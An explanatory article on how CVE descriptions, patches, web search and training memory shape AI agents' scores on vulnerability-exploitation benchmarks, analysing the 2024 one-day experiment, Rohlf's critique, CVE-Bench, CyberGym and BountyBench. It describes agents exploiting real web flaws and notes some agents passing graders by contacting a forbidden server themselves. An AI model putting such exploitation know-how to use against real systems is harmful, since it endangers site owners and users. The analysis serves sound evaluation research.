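# How internet, documentation and advisory access changes AI exploitation results

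## Disclosed vulnerabilities and the information an agent can use

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading other people's data or taking control of the machine. Exploiting a vulnerability means using it to do this. In recent years researchers have tested whether AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and runs commands, can exploit vulnerabilities without human help. Many of these tests use vulnerabilities that are already public. Notices about them are on the web, and the software's maker has usually fixed them. An agent's score depends partly on its skill and partly on how much of that public information it has. Telling the two apart requires knowing what becomes public about a vulnerability, when, and in how much detail.

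### From discovery to public exploit

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of exploitation tasks, uses CVE-2024-4223 as its worked example. This flaw in Tutor LMS, a plugin that adds online courses to WordPress websites, went through most of the usual disclosure sequence. Villu Orav found it, and until Orav told anyone, it was a true zero-day, a flaw known only to its finder.

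The next step is a private report. Wordfence, a company that sells a firewall for WordPress sites and pays researchers for reports, reserved the catalogue number on 26 April 2024, so it presumably had Orav's report by then. Wordfence's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Patched in Tutor LMS WordPress Plugin* (2024) lists the dates of the private exchange for another flaw in the same plugin, CVE-2024-1751. A researcher submitted that flaw on 15 February 2024. A week later Wordfence confirmed that the researcher's proof of concept worked and contacted Themeum, the plugin's maker. (A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or script that triggers a vulnerability, though it may stop short of a usable attack.) Wordfence sent the full details on 24 February, and Themeum released a fix on 11 March. The public had nothing to read about the flaw during the 25 days between the researcher's submission and the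 fix.

Themeum fixed CVE-2024-4223 in version 2.7.1 of its *Tutor LMS* plugin, dated 14 May 2024. Only one of the seven changelog lines for that version mentions vulnerabilities: "Resolved critical security vulnerabilities". Someone who reads only the changelog learns that the previous version has a serious problem, but not what it is. Because the plugin's code is public, anyone can compare the two versions line by line and see where Themeum added a missing check. The patch is therefore a more precise source about the flaw than most of what was written about it later.

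Wordfence published the entry on 16 May in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the catalogue is a voluntary, international effort, and authorised organisations such as Wordfence assign the CVE numbers. Each entry must include its number, the affected products, a description and references to public sources, according to the CVE Program's *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services* (2025).

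The CVE Program's *CVE-2024-4223* (2024) attributes the flaw to "a missing capability check on multiple functions" in all versions up to 2.7.0. WordPress uses a capability check to test whether the current user may perform an action. Without it, an attacker with no account can add, change or delete data, and Wordfence rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. The entry describes the kind of mistake, the affected versions and the possible damage, but it does not specify which functions lack the check, which web address leads to them, or what a request to that address must contain.

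The entry does link to the patch, which Zhu and colleagues used to locate the vulnerable address. They then wrote a request that got past WordPress's authentication and deleted database entries. Setting up the software and reproducing the attack typically took them between 5 and 24 person-hours for each flaw in their benchmark, which is a fair indication of how much work can remain after a flaw is public.

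Other CVE entries leave the agent less to work out. GCVE's *CVE-2024-4351* covers a related flaw in the paid edition of Tutor LMS, disclosed on the same day, and names the function that lacks the check. Zhu and colleagues also print the description of a flaw in D-Tale, a data-viewing tool. That description includes the cause (a secret key written into the code) and the web address where the attack takes place. Entries this specific seem to be among the better ones, since *CVE-Factory* (2026), a paper on building security tasks from the CVE catalogue, calls the catalogue's descriptions and references sparse.

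The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), republishes CVE entries and adds analysis. For the Tutor LMS flaw, the analysis took eight months. According to the change history on the tracking site cvefeed.io, in *CVE-2024-4223* (2024), the NVD received the entry on 16 May 2024 and NIST analysed it on 24 January 2025. NIST then added a machine-readable range of affected versions and the label "Patch" on the link to the code change, which was the most useful link in the entry and had been unlabelled until then. Delays and gaps like this may become more common, because NIST announced in April 2026 that it no longer aims to analyse every entry. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database*, the agency will also stop routinely producing its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one.

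Some flaws also get a detailed write-up. Wordfence's article on CVE-2024-1751 prints the faulty code, identifies the function and the request parameter at fault, and explains why one common attack technique fails there while a slower one works. A competent reader could develop an attack much faster from that article than from a CVE description. An advisory is any public notice of a vulnerability, from a one-paragraph CVE description to a long analysis by the vendor or finder, so it matters a great deal which kind researchers mean when they report that an agent "had the advisory".

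The last stage is a public exploit, meaning working attack code that anyone can download. CVE-2024-4223 may never have reached it. On the day the entry appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked its exploitation status as "none", which means no known attacks and no public PoC. The list of GitHub exploits at cvefeed.io was still empty in June 2025, and a 2026 copy of OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-4223* (2024) shows the flaw as absent from the catalogue of vulnerabilities with known attacks. These records do not rule out exploit code elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues have a working exploit, but according to the notes to their code, uiuc-kang-lab's *CVE-Bench*, they do not plan to release all their exploits, because future models might learn the answers in training. The Tutor LMS flaw is not unusual in lacking public attack code. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that public vulnerability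 reports often contain a text description but no working PoC.

### Agents, harnesses and the meaning of success

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, the model works in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs it, and the model uses the output to write the next command. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions (the prompt), the tools, the limits and the network access.

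In the Tutor LMS task, the prompt contains the address of a test copy of the site, a user name and password for an instructor account, and a list of eight acceptable attack outcomes. It forbids guessing passwords by brute force and attacking anything other than the site. Zhu and colleagues allowed 30 rounds of the loop, with up to 120 seconds for each command. They also gave one agent sqlmap, a free program that automatically detects and exploits SQL injection, a common family of database flaws. Such a tool contains a good deal of attack knowledge, so a score always reflects both the model and its harness.

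Because the target is a test copy, the testers can inspect the damage directly. After a run on the Tutor LMS site, an automatic grader checks for the eight outcomes. For example, it compares a checksum of the site's posts table, looks for a new file in a set location, and reads the administrator's last login time. Any one outcome counts as a success. The grader cannot determine which flaw the agent used, so an agent that gets in through a different flaw in the same site also passes.

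Wang and colleagues test whether agents can trigger a particular flaw. Their agents must write a proof of concept (PoC) for a memory error, a bug in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. The PoC counts only if it crashes the unpatched version of the program and does not crash the patched one. This is a stricter test of whether the agent triggered the right flaw, but a weaker test of harm, since crashing a program often falls far short of controlling it.

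Automatic graders also make mistakes. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes tasks in which the agent had to make the target site contact a forbidden server. Some agents contacted the server themselves and passed. In two other tasks, the grader accepted a failed login as a success. The revised version corrects these errors, so scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

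An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent makes five attempts to exploit each of ten flaws. It succeeds all five times on the first flaw, once each on the second and third, and never on the other seven. Seven of the 50 attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 14%. The agent exploits three of the ten flaws at least once, so pass@5 is 30%.

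Pass@1 alone does not determine pass@5. If every attempt on every flaw had an independent 14% chance of success, the expected pass@5 would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. The actual figure in the example is lower because most of the successes fall on one easy flaw. Pass@5 is more relevant for an attacker who can retry freely, and pass@1 for one whom a defender may notice after the first attempt.

### The zero-day and one-day settings

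Breaking into a system requires finding a flaw and turning it into an attack that achieves something. Test designers try to separate these two tasks by changing what the agent receives at the start.

In a one-day setting, the agent gets public information about a disclosed vulnerability that the target has not patched. Despite the name, the flaw may have been public for years. In a zero-day setting, the agent gets no information about the vulnerability, even if it is publicly known. In the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, the one-day prompt opens with the NVD description and includes an instruction to exploit that vulnerability. The zero-day prompt has an instruction to "find and exploit potential vulnerabilities" in the site. The zero-day task therefore requires both discovery and exploitation. The one-day task is mostly exploitation, although an agent with a description as vague as the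 Tutor LMS one still has to search for the right functions.

The zero-day setting only partly reproduces the position of someone hunting for a true zero-day. CVE-2024-4223 has been public since May 2024, and a model may have learned about it from the patch, the CVE entry or the many copies of that entry online. The prompt also directs the agent to one site and tells it not to stop until one of the eight attacks has worked, which strongly suggests that the site has a serious flaw. A person searching for an unknown flaw in a well-maintained product does not know whether one exists. Success in a zero-day setting is therefore evidence that an agent can find a flaw in a target chosen because it has one, but weaker evidence that it can discover flaws in general.

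### How information reaches an agent

Information about a disclosed flaw can reach an agent by four routes, and cutting the agent off from the public internet closes only one of them.

| Route | What it could bring for CVE-2024-4223 | Closed by cutting internet access? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The CVE description | No |
| Supplied files | The plugin's code, the patch, a write-up | No |
| Search during the run | The CVE entry, its links, any public exploit | Yes |
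| Training memory | Whatever the model retained from the same pages | No |

Testers fully control the prompt and the supplied files. Wang and colleagues, for example, can give an agent the code alone, or add a description, a record of where the program crashed, or the patch. Testers have less control over search, because they decide whether the agent can reach the web but not what it finds there. On the Tutor LMS task, an agent with web access and no description might notice the plugin's name and version on the test site, search for them, and find the CVE entry. It would then have one-day information even though the tester had given it a zero-day prompt.

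Training memory is the least visible route. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in early 2024 cannot remember the CVE-2024-4223 entry, which did not exist yet, but it could still know the plugin's older code and perhaps Wordfence's article on the earlier flaw. A model with a cutoff in 2025 may have seen the description and the patch, though it may not be able to recall them. Testers can limit the problem by using flaws disclosed after the cutoff. They can also remove fixed answers from the test. The revised benchmark of Zhu and colleagues generates new secrets at run time for the agent to steal, in case earlier ones had ended up in training data. This stops a model from reciting a memorized secret, but the model may still remember how the attack works.

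An agent can therefore be offline without being uninformed. In an offline harness, the agent can reach the test target but not the public internet, while a connected harness lets it search or download from the web. An offline agent with a detailed write-up in its prompt may be far better informed than a connected agent that never searches. To make an agent close to uninformed about a flaw, a tester has to withhold the description, leave out the patch and similar files, cut off the internet, and choose a flaw that became public after the model's training cutoff. A flaw that meets the last condition for one model may not meet it for a newer one. The Tutor LMS flaw was recent when Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark, but models released in 2026 generally have cutoffs well after May 2024, so they may have learned about the flaw in training even if they are tested offline with a zero-day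 prompt.

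## The 2024 experiment that removed the CVE description

The contrast between one-day and zero-day scores dates back to an experiment from April 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent the CVE descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 13 of them. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. Daniel Kang, one of the four researchers, later worked on CVE-Bench. The agent ran on GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The size of the drop still needs explaining, because the descriptions may have helped the agent in several ways.

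### The flaws, the agent and the scores

Fourteen of the 15 flaws came from the CVE catalogue. The other came from a 2017 academic paper on ACIDRain, which attacks a database through carefully timed simultaneous requests. Thieves used a form of this attack to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the flaws were in web applications, but the set also included flaws in a Python package and in runc, a program that runs containers (isolated environments for software). Eight were rated high or critical in severity.

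Fang and colleagues rebuilt the vulnerable software in a sandbox, so they could use only open-source programs. They dropped flaws they could not reproduce, in some cases because the CVE description had too little detail. The remaining flaws were therefore more likely to have usable descriptions. That probably raised the score with the description and made the gap between the scores with and without it look larger than it would be for a random sample of the CVE catalogue.

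The agent used 91 lines of code to connect GPT-4 to a terminal, a browser, web search, a file editor and a tool for running code. The prompt encouraged it to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. The researchers had no automatic grader, so they judged by hand whether each attack had worked.

With the description, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts (a pass@5 of 86.7%). Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, exploited none of the flaws with the same descriptions and tools. Two free vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, although the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws.

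GPT-4 failed to exploit two of the flaws. One was in Iris, a web application for teams that respond to security incidents, where the agent could not navigate the menus. The other was in Hertzbeat, a monitoring tool. The detailed description of that flaw was in Chinese, and the researchers suspected that this confused the agent, whose prompt was in English.

Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff of 6 November 2023. The agent exploited nine of them when given the CVE description. Memory of the CVE entries from training cannot explain these nine successes, but it could have helped with the four older flaws, all of which the agent exploited.

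### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An agent without a description can fail because it never finds the flaw, or because it finds the flaw and cannot exploit it. Fang and colleagues counted how often the agent identified the right flaw in at least one of its five attempts. It did so for five of the 15 flaws, and it exploited one of those five. The overall success rate is the product of the two steps:

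P(success) = P(identify the flaw) × P(exploit it once identified)

1/15 = 5/15 × 1/5

Discovery was thus a large part of the problem, but apparently not all of it. With the description, the agent exploited 13 of 15 flaws. Without it, the agent identified five and exploited one. If it had exploited the flaws it identified as reliably as it did with the description, its expected success rate would have been 5/15 × 13/15, or about 29%, which is roughly four flaws.

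The description seems to do more than identify the flaw. A good one may specify the page or function at fault, the kind of input that triggers the mistake, and what an attacker gains. An agent can correctly conclude that a site is vulnerable to a certain type of attack without knowing any of these details. Fang and colleagues do not define how precise an identification had to be, so some of the five identifications may have been little more than the right type of attack.

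Without the description, the agent took an average of 21.3 actions per run, compared with 24.3 with it, even though it had more to do. The researchers suspected that this was partly because GPT-4 could handle only a limited amount of text at once. They also noticed that, without a description, the agent would list several types of attack, choose one and stay with it. For example, it might try many forms of SQL injection and never go back to test for anything else.

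However, the 29% figure is probably too high a standard. The 13 out of 15 is a pass@5 score, so it reflects five attempts at each flaw by an agent that already knew what the flaw was. In the runs without a description, a flaw counted as identified if the agent recognised it in just one of five attempts, so some identified flaws may have had only one informed attempt. Informed single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. One such attempt at each of the five identified flaws would give an expected success rate of 5/15 × 40%, or about 13%. That is two of the 15 flaws, one more than the agent exploited.

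Suppose the agent had the same, independent chance of exploiting each of the five flaws it identified. If that chance were 13/15, it would exploit one or none of them only about 0.1% of the time. If it were 40%, this would happen about a third of the time. The paper does not report how many attempts identified each flaw, so we can't tell which figure is closer. The apparent extra difficulty of exploiting a flaw after identifying it may only reflect how few attempts got that far.

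Even without this problem, five flaws are too few for a firm estimate. The 95% confidence interval for one success out of five is about 0.5% to 72%. The main result is much better supported, with intervals of about 60% to 98% for 13 out of 15 and about 0.2% to 32% for one out of 15. The description, or something that came with it, clearly made a large difference on this kind of flaw, but the evidence for the split between finding and exploiting is only suggestive.

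One of the published figures is also inconsistent with the others. Fang and colleagues report that the agent identified 55.6% of the flaws that became public after the cutoff. There were 11 such flaws, and the agent identified only five flaws in the entire set, so the rate could not have been higher than 5/11, or 45%. The researchers may have divided five by nine, the number of post-cutoff flaws that the agent exploited with the description, which does give 55.6%. This is a guess, but if it is right, all five identified flaws were post-cutoff, and the agent identified none of the four older ones that it might have remembered.

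### Rohlf's objection

The agent had web search throughout, which press coverage tended to miss. For instance, Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) said that the agent had only the security advisories to work from.

Ten days after the paper appeared, Chris Rohlf based a critique on this point in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He searched for public exploits and found them for 11 of the flaws. The NVD entry for each one linked to the exploit, and often that link was the first Google result. Most of the exploits were a few lines long. For a flaw in the ticketing system alf.io, the attack seemed to consist of requesting one web address and reading a secret key from the reply. Rohlf concluded that the agent had probably fetched existing exploits and adapted them. That would make GPT-4 a useful part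 of an automated scanner, but it would not show that the model could work out an attack from a description.

Rohlf also tried giving GPT-4 only a CVE description. The attempt failed because the exploit needed a particular file descriptor (a number a running program uses to refer to an open file), which the public exploits mentioned but the description did not. Rohlf does not say which flaw this was, but the detail matches the one in runc, which leaks a file descriptor and so lets an attacker escape from a container.

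This trial is limited evidence because it covered one flaw and Rohlf seems to have put the description to GPT-4 directly, without an agent's tools. An agent with a terminal and a test copy of runc could have tried one number after another until something worked. Two months later, Kang made a similar point about chatbots in general in IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024), explaining that a chatbot without access to the target depends on a person's account of what is there.

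The wider objection is harder to dismiss, because nobody outside the group could check what the agent had done. Fang and colleagues did not publish the code or transcripts, and they withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request, though they offered to share it privately. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a paper on automated attacks against Linux systems, lists their work as having "no sources/prompts" in its reproducibility comparison. Rohlf adds that Fang and colleagues' paper does not make clear whether the agent could inspect the vulnerable code, which would have given it another source of information.

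The published numbers give mixed evidence on whether the agent copied its attacks. Rohlf found exploits for 11 flaws and the agent exploited 13, so at least two of its successes were on flaws for which Rohlf found no exploit. The runc attack took 10.6 actions on average, the fewest of all 15, as one would expect if the agent had quickly found the short command that works. The alf.io attack took 35.2 actions, surprisingly many for an agent that already had the one address it needed. Nine other models with the same tools never succeeded, which is a little odd if copying a few lines from the web was enough, although the researchers observed that GPT-3.5 and the open models were much worse at using tools.

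Rohlf's evidence therefore shows that the agent could have looked up most of the answers, but not that it did. Some of the 11 exploits may not have been online during the tests, since several of the flaws had become public only weeks before the paper.

Fang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Three days before the critique, Kang told Dark Reading that the agent did nothing "an expert human couldn't do". Kang thereby conceded that the abilities were not new, but did not address where the attacks came from. Rohlf also doubted that models of the time could exploit complex flaws at all. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches, although this does not establish what GPT-4 did in 2024.

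### The missing half of the design

The experiment varied one source of information, the description, and left another, web search, in place. Separating their effects takes four conditions:

| | Web search | No web search |
|---|---|---|
| CVE description | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | Not tested |
| No description | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | Not tested |

The agent could search the web both with and without the CVE description. Under those conditions, the description raised its success rate by 80 percentage points. The effect may be different for an agent without web search.

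Removing the CVE description took away both its text and a good search query. An agent with the description could go straight to the flaw's NVD entry and its links, while an agent without it could still search but had no particular flaw to look up. Fang and colleagues do not report how often the agent searched in either condition.

The published results don't show how much search contributed to the 87% score. Suppose an agent with neither the description nor search would also score 7%. If an agent with the description but no search scored 80%, search would have added only about seven points, and Rohlf's objection would hardly matter. If that agent scored 20%, about 67 of the 87 points would depend on having search as well as the description, and Rohlf would be largely right.

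Rohlf called for a test of the condition in the top right of the table, where the model has the CVE description but no internet access. The failed GPT-4 trial is a single observation of that condition, and it doesn't quite fit because the model apparently wasn't working as an agent. Later benchmarks vary the supplied information much more carefully.

The agent in the bottom right has neither a description nor web search. Its position is closer to that of someone who must find a flaw unaided, although it may still have information about the flaw from training. The Illinois group designed its next experiment to test this condition.

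### Teams of agents without a description

In June 2024 the group released the first version of *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (final version Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026). The group used a team because the agent working alone tended to choose one type of attack and never go back to try another. In the team, a planning agent explores the website and decides what to look for and on which pages. A manager then chooses among six specialist agents, passes on what earlier runs have found, and can send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions. Four of the specialists each handle one common type of web attack, one operates the ZAP scanner, and the last is a general web hacker.

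"Zero-day" in the title refers to the test setting. All 14 flaws in the final version had CVE numbers and had become public between February and May 2024, after the cutoff of the GPT-4 version tested. Schneier (2024), in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that the agents were not finding new vulnerabilities. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still wrongly describes the flaws as "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities".

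This time the researchers addressed web search. They write that they manually ensured that the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities, through search engines or otherwise. The paper does not cite Rohlf, but this precaution removes the main ground for the objection, at least for the team's own score. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on another system of cooperating agents, mentions the precaution while putting "zero-day vulnerabilities" in quotation marks.

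The team of agents reached a pass@5 of 42%, or six of the 14 flaws, and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded. The June 2024 version of the paper reported 53% on a set of 15 flaws, according to IT Brew. Zhu and colleagues also tested the single agent from April without a description. The team's pass@5 was twice as high and its success rate per attempt was 4.3 times as high, which implies a pass@5 of about 21% and a per-attempt rate of about 4% for the single agent. In April the same design had scored 7% at pass@5. Only four flaws appear in both sets, so the rise from one success to about three may be due only to the different choice of flaws.

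With a description, the single agent exploited roughly three-quarters of the flaws at pass@5, about 1.8 times the team's rate. This figure can fill the top right of the table only if the ban on looking things up also covered that agent, which the paper does not make clear. If it did, the result is fairly strong evidence that the agent did not need public exploits. However, the agent also received the vulnerable endpoints (the web addresses where the flaws could be reached), which it did not have in April, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the description and the location.

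Dividing the work among specialist agents, coordinated by a planner and manager, made up for part of the missing information. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the specialists with one generic agent, pass@5 fell by half. When they kept the specialists but called them at random, without the planner and manager, it fell to a sixth of the full team's score, or about one flaw in 14. The specialists also had general guides to web attacks, and without these pass@5 fell by a fifth. Replacing GPT-4 with OpenAI's newer o3 did not help. The team scored 36%, largely because o3 copied commands from the guides without adapting them to the site in 30% of attempts.

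A run on flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites, shows what the team of agents added. The planner first used the specialist in cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script to run in other users' browsers. That specialist's first attempt stopped early, its second found a cross-site scripting flaw other than the one in the CVE entry, and its third found the listed one. The database specialist then failed three times, but its reports helped direct the third specialist to the administration pages, where it exploited a different listed flaw, CVE-2024-24524, on its first attempt. That flaw lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into changing the site. In April, Fang and colleagues had used the same flaw to show how a single agent without the CVE description gets stuck on one type of attack.

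Each successful exploit also cost more without the description. The team of agents cost $4.39 per run in model fees, and with 18% of runs succeeding, each successful exploit cost about $24. The April agent, which had the descriptions, cost $3.52 per run and $8.80 per exploit. The cost per run was only about 25% higher without them, so most of the difference came from the lower success rate, though the two experiments used different agents and mostly different flaws.

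The team failed to exploit some flaws, however it divided the work. Exploiting the flaw in alf.io requires requesting a particular address that neither the website nor the public documentation mentions, and the team never found it. The April agent, which had the CVE description and web search, exploited the same flaw. The team also failed to exploit a database flaw in an administration panel, where the vulnerable address was similarly hard to find and the page had no visible input field to suggest an attack. Zhu and colleagues propose that agents make up for the missing information with a long brute-force search for hidden addresses.

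## What each added piece of information is worth

The first 2024 experiment compared only two conditions, with the CVE description (87%) and without it (7%). Newer benchmarks keep the vulnerable software fixed and give the agent progressively more information about the flaw, in steps called information levels. The difference in results between two levels is an estimate of how much the added information helps that agent on those flaws.

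Four benchmarks use this design. CVE-Bench (Zhu and colleagues) has two levels, and CyberGym (Wang and colleagues) has four. BountyBench (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also has four, built from flaw reports that had earned their finders a reward, known as a bug bounty. AGENTCYBERRANGE (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has three, with one version of the levels for flaws in websites and another for attacks that spread through an internal network.

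| Benchmark | What the agent has at the lowest level | What the higher levels add, in order |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | The address of a running site | CVE description |
| CyberGym | Source code and a way to run test inputs | Description; crash trace; patch and fixed code |
| BountyBench | Source code with its history, running servers, logins | Weakness type; report title; full report and a verifier |
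| AgentCyberRange, web | The address of a running site | Vulnerable addresses; type of flaw at each |
| AgentCyberRange, network | The address of an entry machine | Network map; CVE numbers and other weaknesses |

"No information" therefore means different things in different benchmarks. An agent at the bottom level of CyberGym can read the program's code, but CVE-Bench does not supply the code, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

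### Why a description can lower the score

CVE-Bench contains 40 flaws in free web applications, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. Zhu and colleagues tested three agents on them, each running a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. T-Agent is the team of specialists from the group's earlier experiment. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that criticises and revises its own plans. Cy-Agent comes from a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden string to retrieve. With five attempts per flaw, the best zero-day score was 13% (about five flaws) and the best one-day score was 25% (about ten).

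The 2025 paper's results section and conclusion give 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting, but its introduction attributes the 13% to teams of agents in the one-day setting. The results section seems more trustworthy, since it compares the two settings directly. Both figures presumably come from the benchmark's original graders, which version 2.0 corrected.

The 12-point gap between 13% without the description (zero-day) and 25% with it (one-day) is a poor measure of what the description was worth, because the two scores apparently belong to different agents. AutoGPT did better without the description than with it, and no agent scored above 13% without it, so AutoGPT's one-day score must have been below 13%. Cy-Agent's was 2.5%, so the 25% must be T-Agent's. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, at about 4% to 27% for five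 out of 40 and about 13% to 41% for ten out of 40.

Surprisingly, AutoGPT did better without a description. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without one, it sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the one in the CVE entry. In one example, the CVE entry describes a database flaw in the page of a payroll program that lists payroll items. AutoGPT tried several kinds of attack on the site's main page, all of which failed, and then found a different database flaw in the login form. It used that flaw to log in as the administrator, which is one of the eight outcomes the grader accepts.

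The case study labels this run one-day, although the results section uses it to explain the zero-day score. Whichever label is right, the site had a flaw that was easier to exploit than the catalogued one. An agent that follows the one-day prompt's instruction to exploit the catalogued flaw may therefore pass over the easier one and fail.

On other tasks the description helped, as expected. For example, the description of a flaw in Spin, a tool for building and running web applications, specified which part of a web request an attacker could change to make Spin contact any server. AutoGPT first tried the wrong port, corrected it, and then built a working request almost directly from the description.

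Tools can supply some of the same information. T-Agent attacked a billing system without the description, but its database specialist ran sqlmap, which identified the vulnerable page and input. The supervising agents then told the specialist to write its own attack, and it failed 12 times before it went back to sqlmap and extracted the data. Database theft made up 68% of T-Agent's successful exploits without the description and 30% with it. This may mean that the description helped most with flaws that sqlmap could not find.

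A description may also change how long an agent works. AutoGPT's runs took about an hour on average in the zero-day setting and less than five minutes in the one-day setting. Yet it processed about a fifth more text in the one-day setting, and the average cost rose from $0.80 to $1.00. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents with a description explore less widely but in more depth.

Two systems from 2026 have since improved on the 13%. PenForge, which creates specialist agents during the test suited to what it finds on the site, exploited 12 of the 40 flaws (30%) in the zero-day setting. AXE, a system for confirming reports of vulnerabilities, also reached 30%, but it receives the type of weakness and the location of the vulnerable code. Because the two systems are built differently, their equal scores don't show how much this extra information helps.

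AXE makes a more useful comparison, between a single agent with the metadata and one without it. The agent with the metadata did 1.75 times as well. On a benchmark of 40 flaws, that could be as few as seven successes against four, so the improvement may rest on just a few flaws. PenForge and AXE both describe their 30% scores as a threefold improvement on earlier work, which implies a baseline of about 10%. The original paper reported 13%, so the baseline probably comes from a later release or a new run.

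### Descriptions written from the patch

CyberGym reduces this problem by including 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on all four levels in OpenHands, a general harness for coding agents, and allowed up to 100 rounds per task.

| Level | Added information | Success rate | Average file searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code only | 3.5% | 31.7 |
| 1 | Description | 9.4% | 30.1 |
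| 2 | Crash trace | Above level 1 | 22.1 |
| 3 | Patch and fixed code | Above level 1 | 27.2 |

The description nearly tripled the number of flaws reproduced, from about 53 to 141, but more than 90% remained unsolved. Level 2 adds a crash trace, which lists the functions, files and line numbers involved when a known crashing input runs. Level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code. Wang and colleagues report that both additions greatly improved on the level-1 score.

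The agent searched the code about a quarter less often when it had the crash trace, as one would expect if the trace helps locate the flaw. Searches rose again with the patch, perhaps because the agent then had two copies of the code to search. Even at level 2, the agent made 22 searches on average, about six of which failed. Knowing a flaw's location is only useful if the agent can find that location in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

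The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds large numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and reports the crashes. To produce the level 1 descriptions, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the message that a developer had written when fixing each flaw, rather than using CVE entries. The researchers told the model to keep the necessary function and file names, leave out how to fix the problem, and add nothing of its own.

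They also dropped flaws whose messages had too little detail. A message such as "Fix illegal memory access" was too vague, but one that named the function and the value to check was acceptable. GPT-4.1 also did this filtering. The researchers audited 150 of the descriptions that passed and judged that six lacked the information needed to locate the flaw.

The resulting descriptions are short, with a median of 24 words, but they can be very specific. One names the function that reads MNG images and explains that the flaw occurs when a certain block of the file is shorter than five bytes. The agent searched for the function's name, learned the block's layout, and found a sample MNG file among the project's tests. The first malformed file it built did not cause a crash, but the second, with one extra byte, did.

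The Tutor LMS entry, by contrast, contains no function name. Wang and colleagues intend level 1 to represent public reports of this kind, and some CVE entries are as detailed as the benchmark's descriptions. But the benchmark excludes vague descriptions, so its scores probably overstate how much an average CVE entry would help on the same flaws. It also excludes the flaws they described, so the scores don't show how an agent would do with a poor description.

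In the MNG run, the agent found that a program for viewing binary files was missing and installed it. The harness therefore seems to have had some access to outside software, which makes it less certain that agents had only the supplied files to work from.

Training memory could also affect how much a description helps. Of the 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, the agent reproduced five without the description (level 0) and eight with it (level 1), or 1.6 times as many. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 48 and 133 of the 1,365 older flaws, or about 2.8 times as many with the description.

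This pattern would appear if a description sometimes helped the model recall a flaw it had seen in training. However, the evidence is weak. The lower figure is based on only eight successes on the newer flaws, and at level 1 the difference between GPT-4.1's success rates on old and new flaws (9.7% and 5.6%) was not statistically significant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on flaws disclosed after its cutoff (12.5%) than on older ones (11.9%).

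### From a weakness type to a full report

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents on 40 flaws, most of them disclosed in 2024 or 2025, from 25 open-source systems. At the lowest of four information levels, called Detect, the agent must find and exploit a flaw with no hint. The second level adds the weakness type from a standard list, for example a failure to check whether a user is allowed to act on a particular record. The third adds the title of the bounty report, and the highest, called Exploit, adds the whole report. Each agent had up to three attempts at every task.

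The best Detect score was 12.5% and the best Exploit score was 67.5%. These are the paper's headline figures, but it would be wrong to subtract one from the other and call the result the value of the report. The 12.5% belongs to OpenAI's Codex CLI running the model o3, and the 67.5% to a custom agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing each agent with itself gives a wide range of gains:

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Gain in points |
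|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 52.5 |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 35.0 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 27.5 |
| Custom agent, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 37.5 |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 55.0 |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 37.5 |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 62.5 |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 35.0 |

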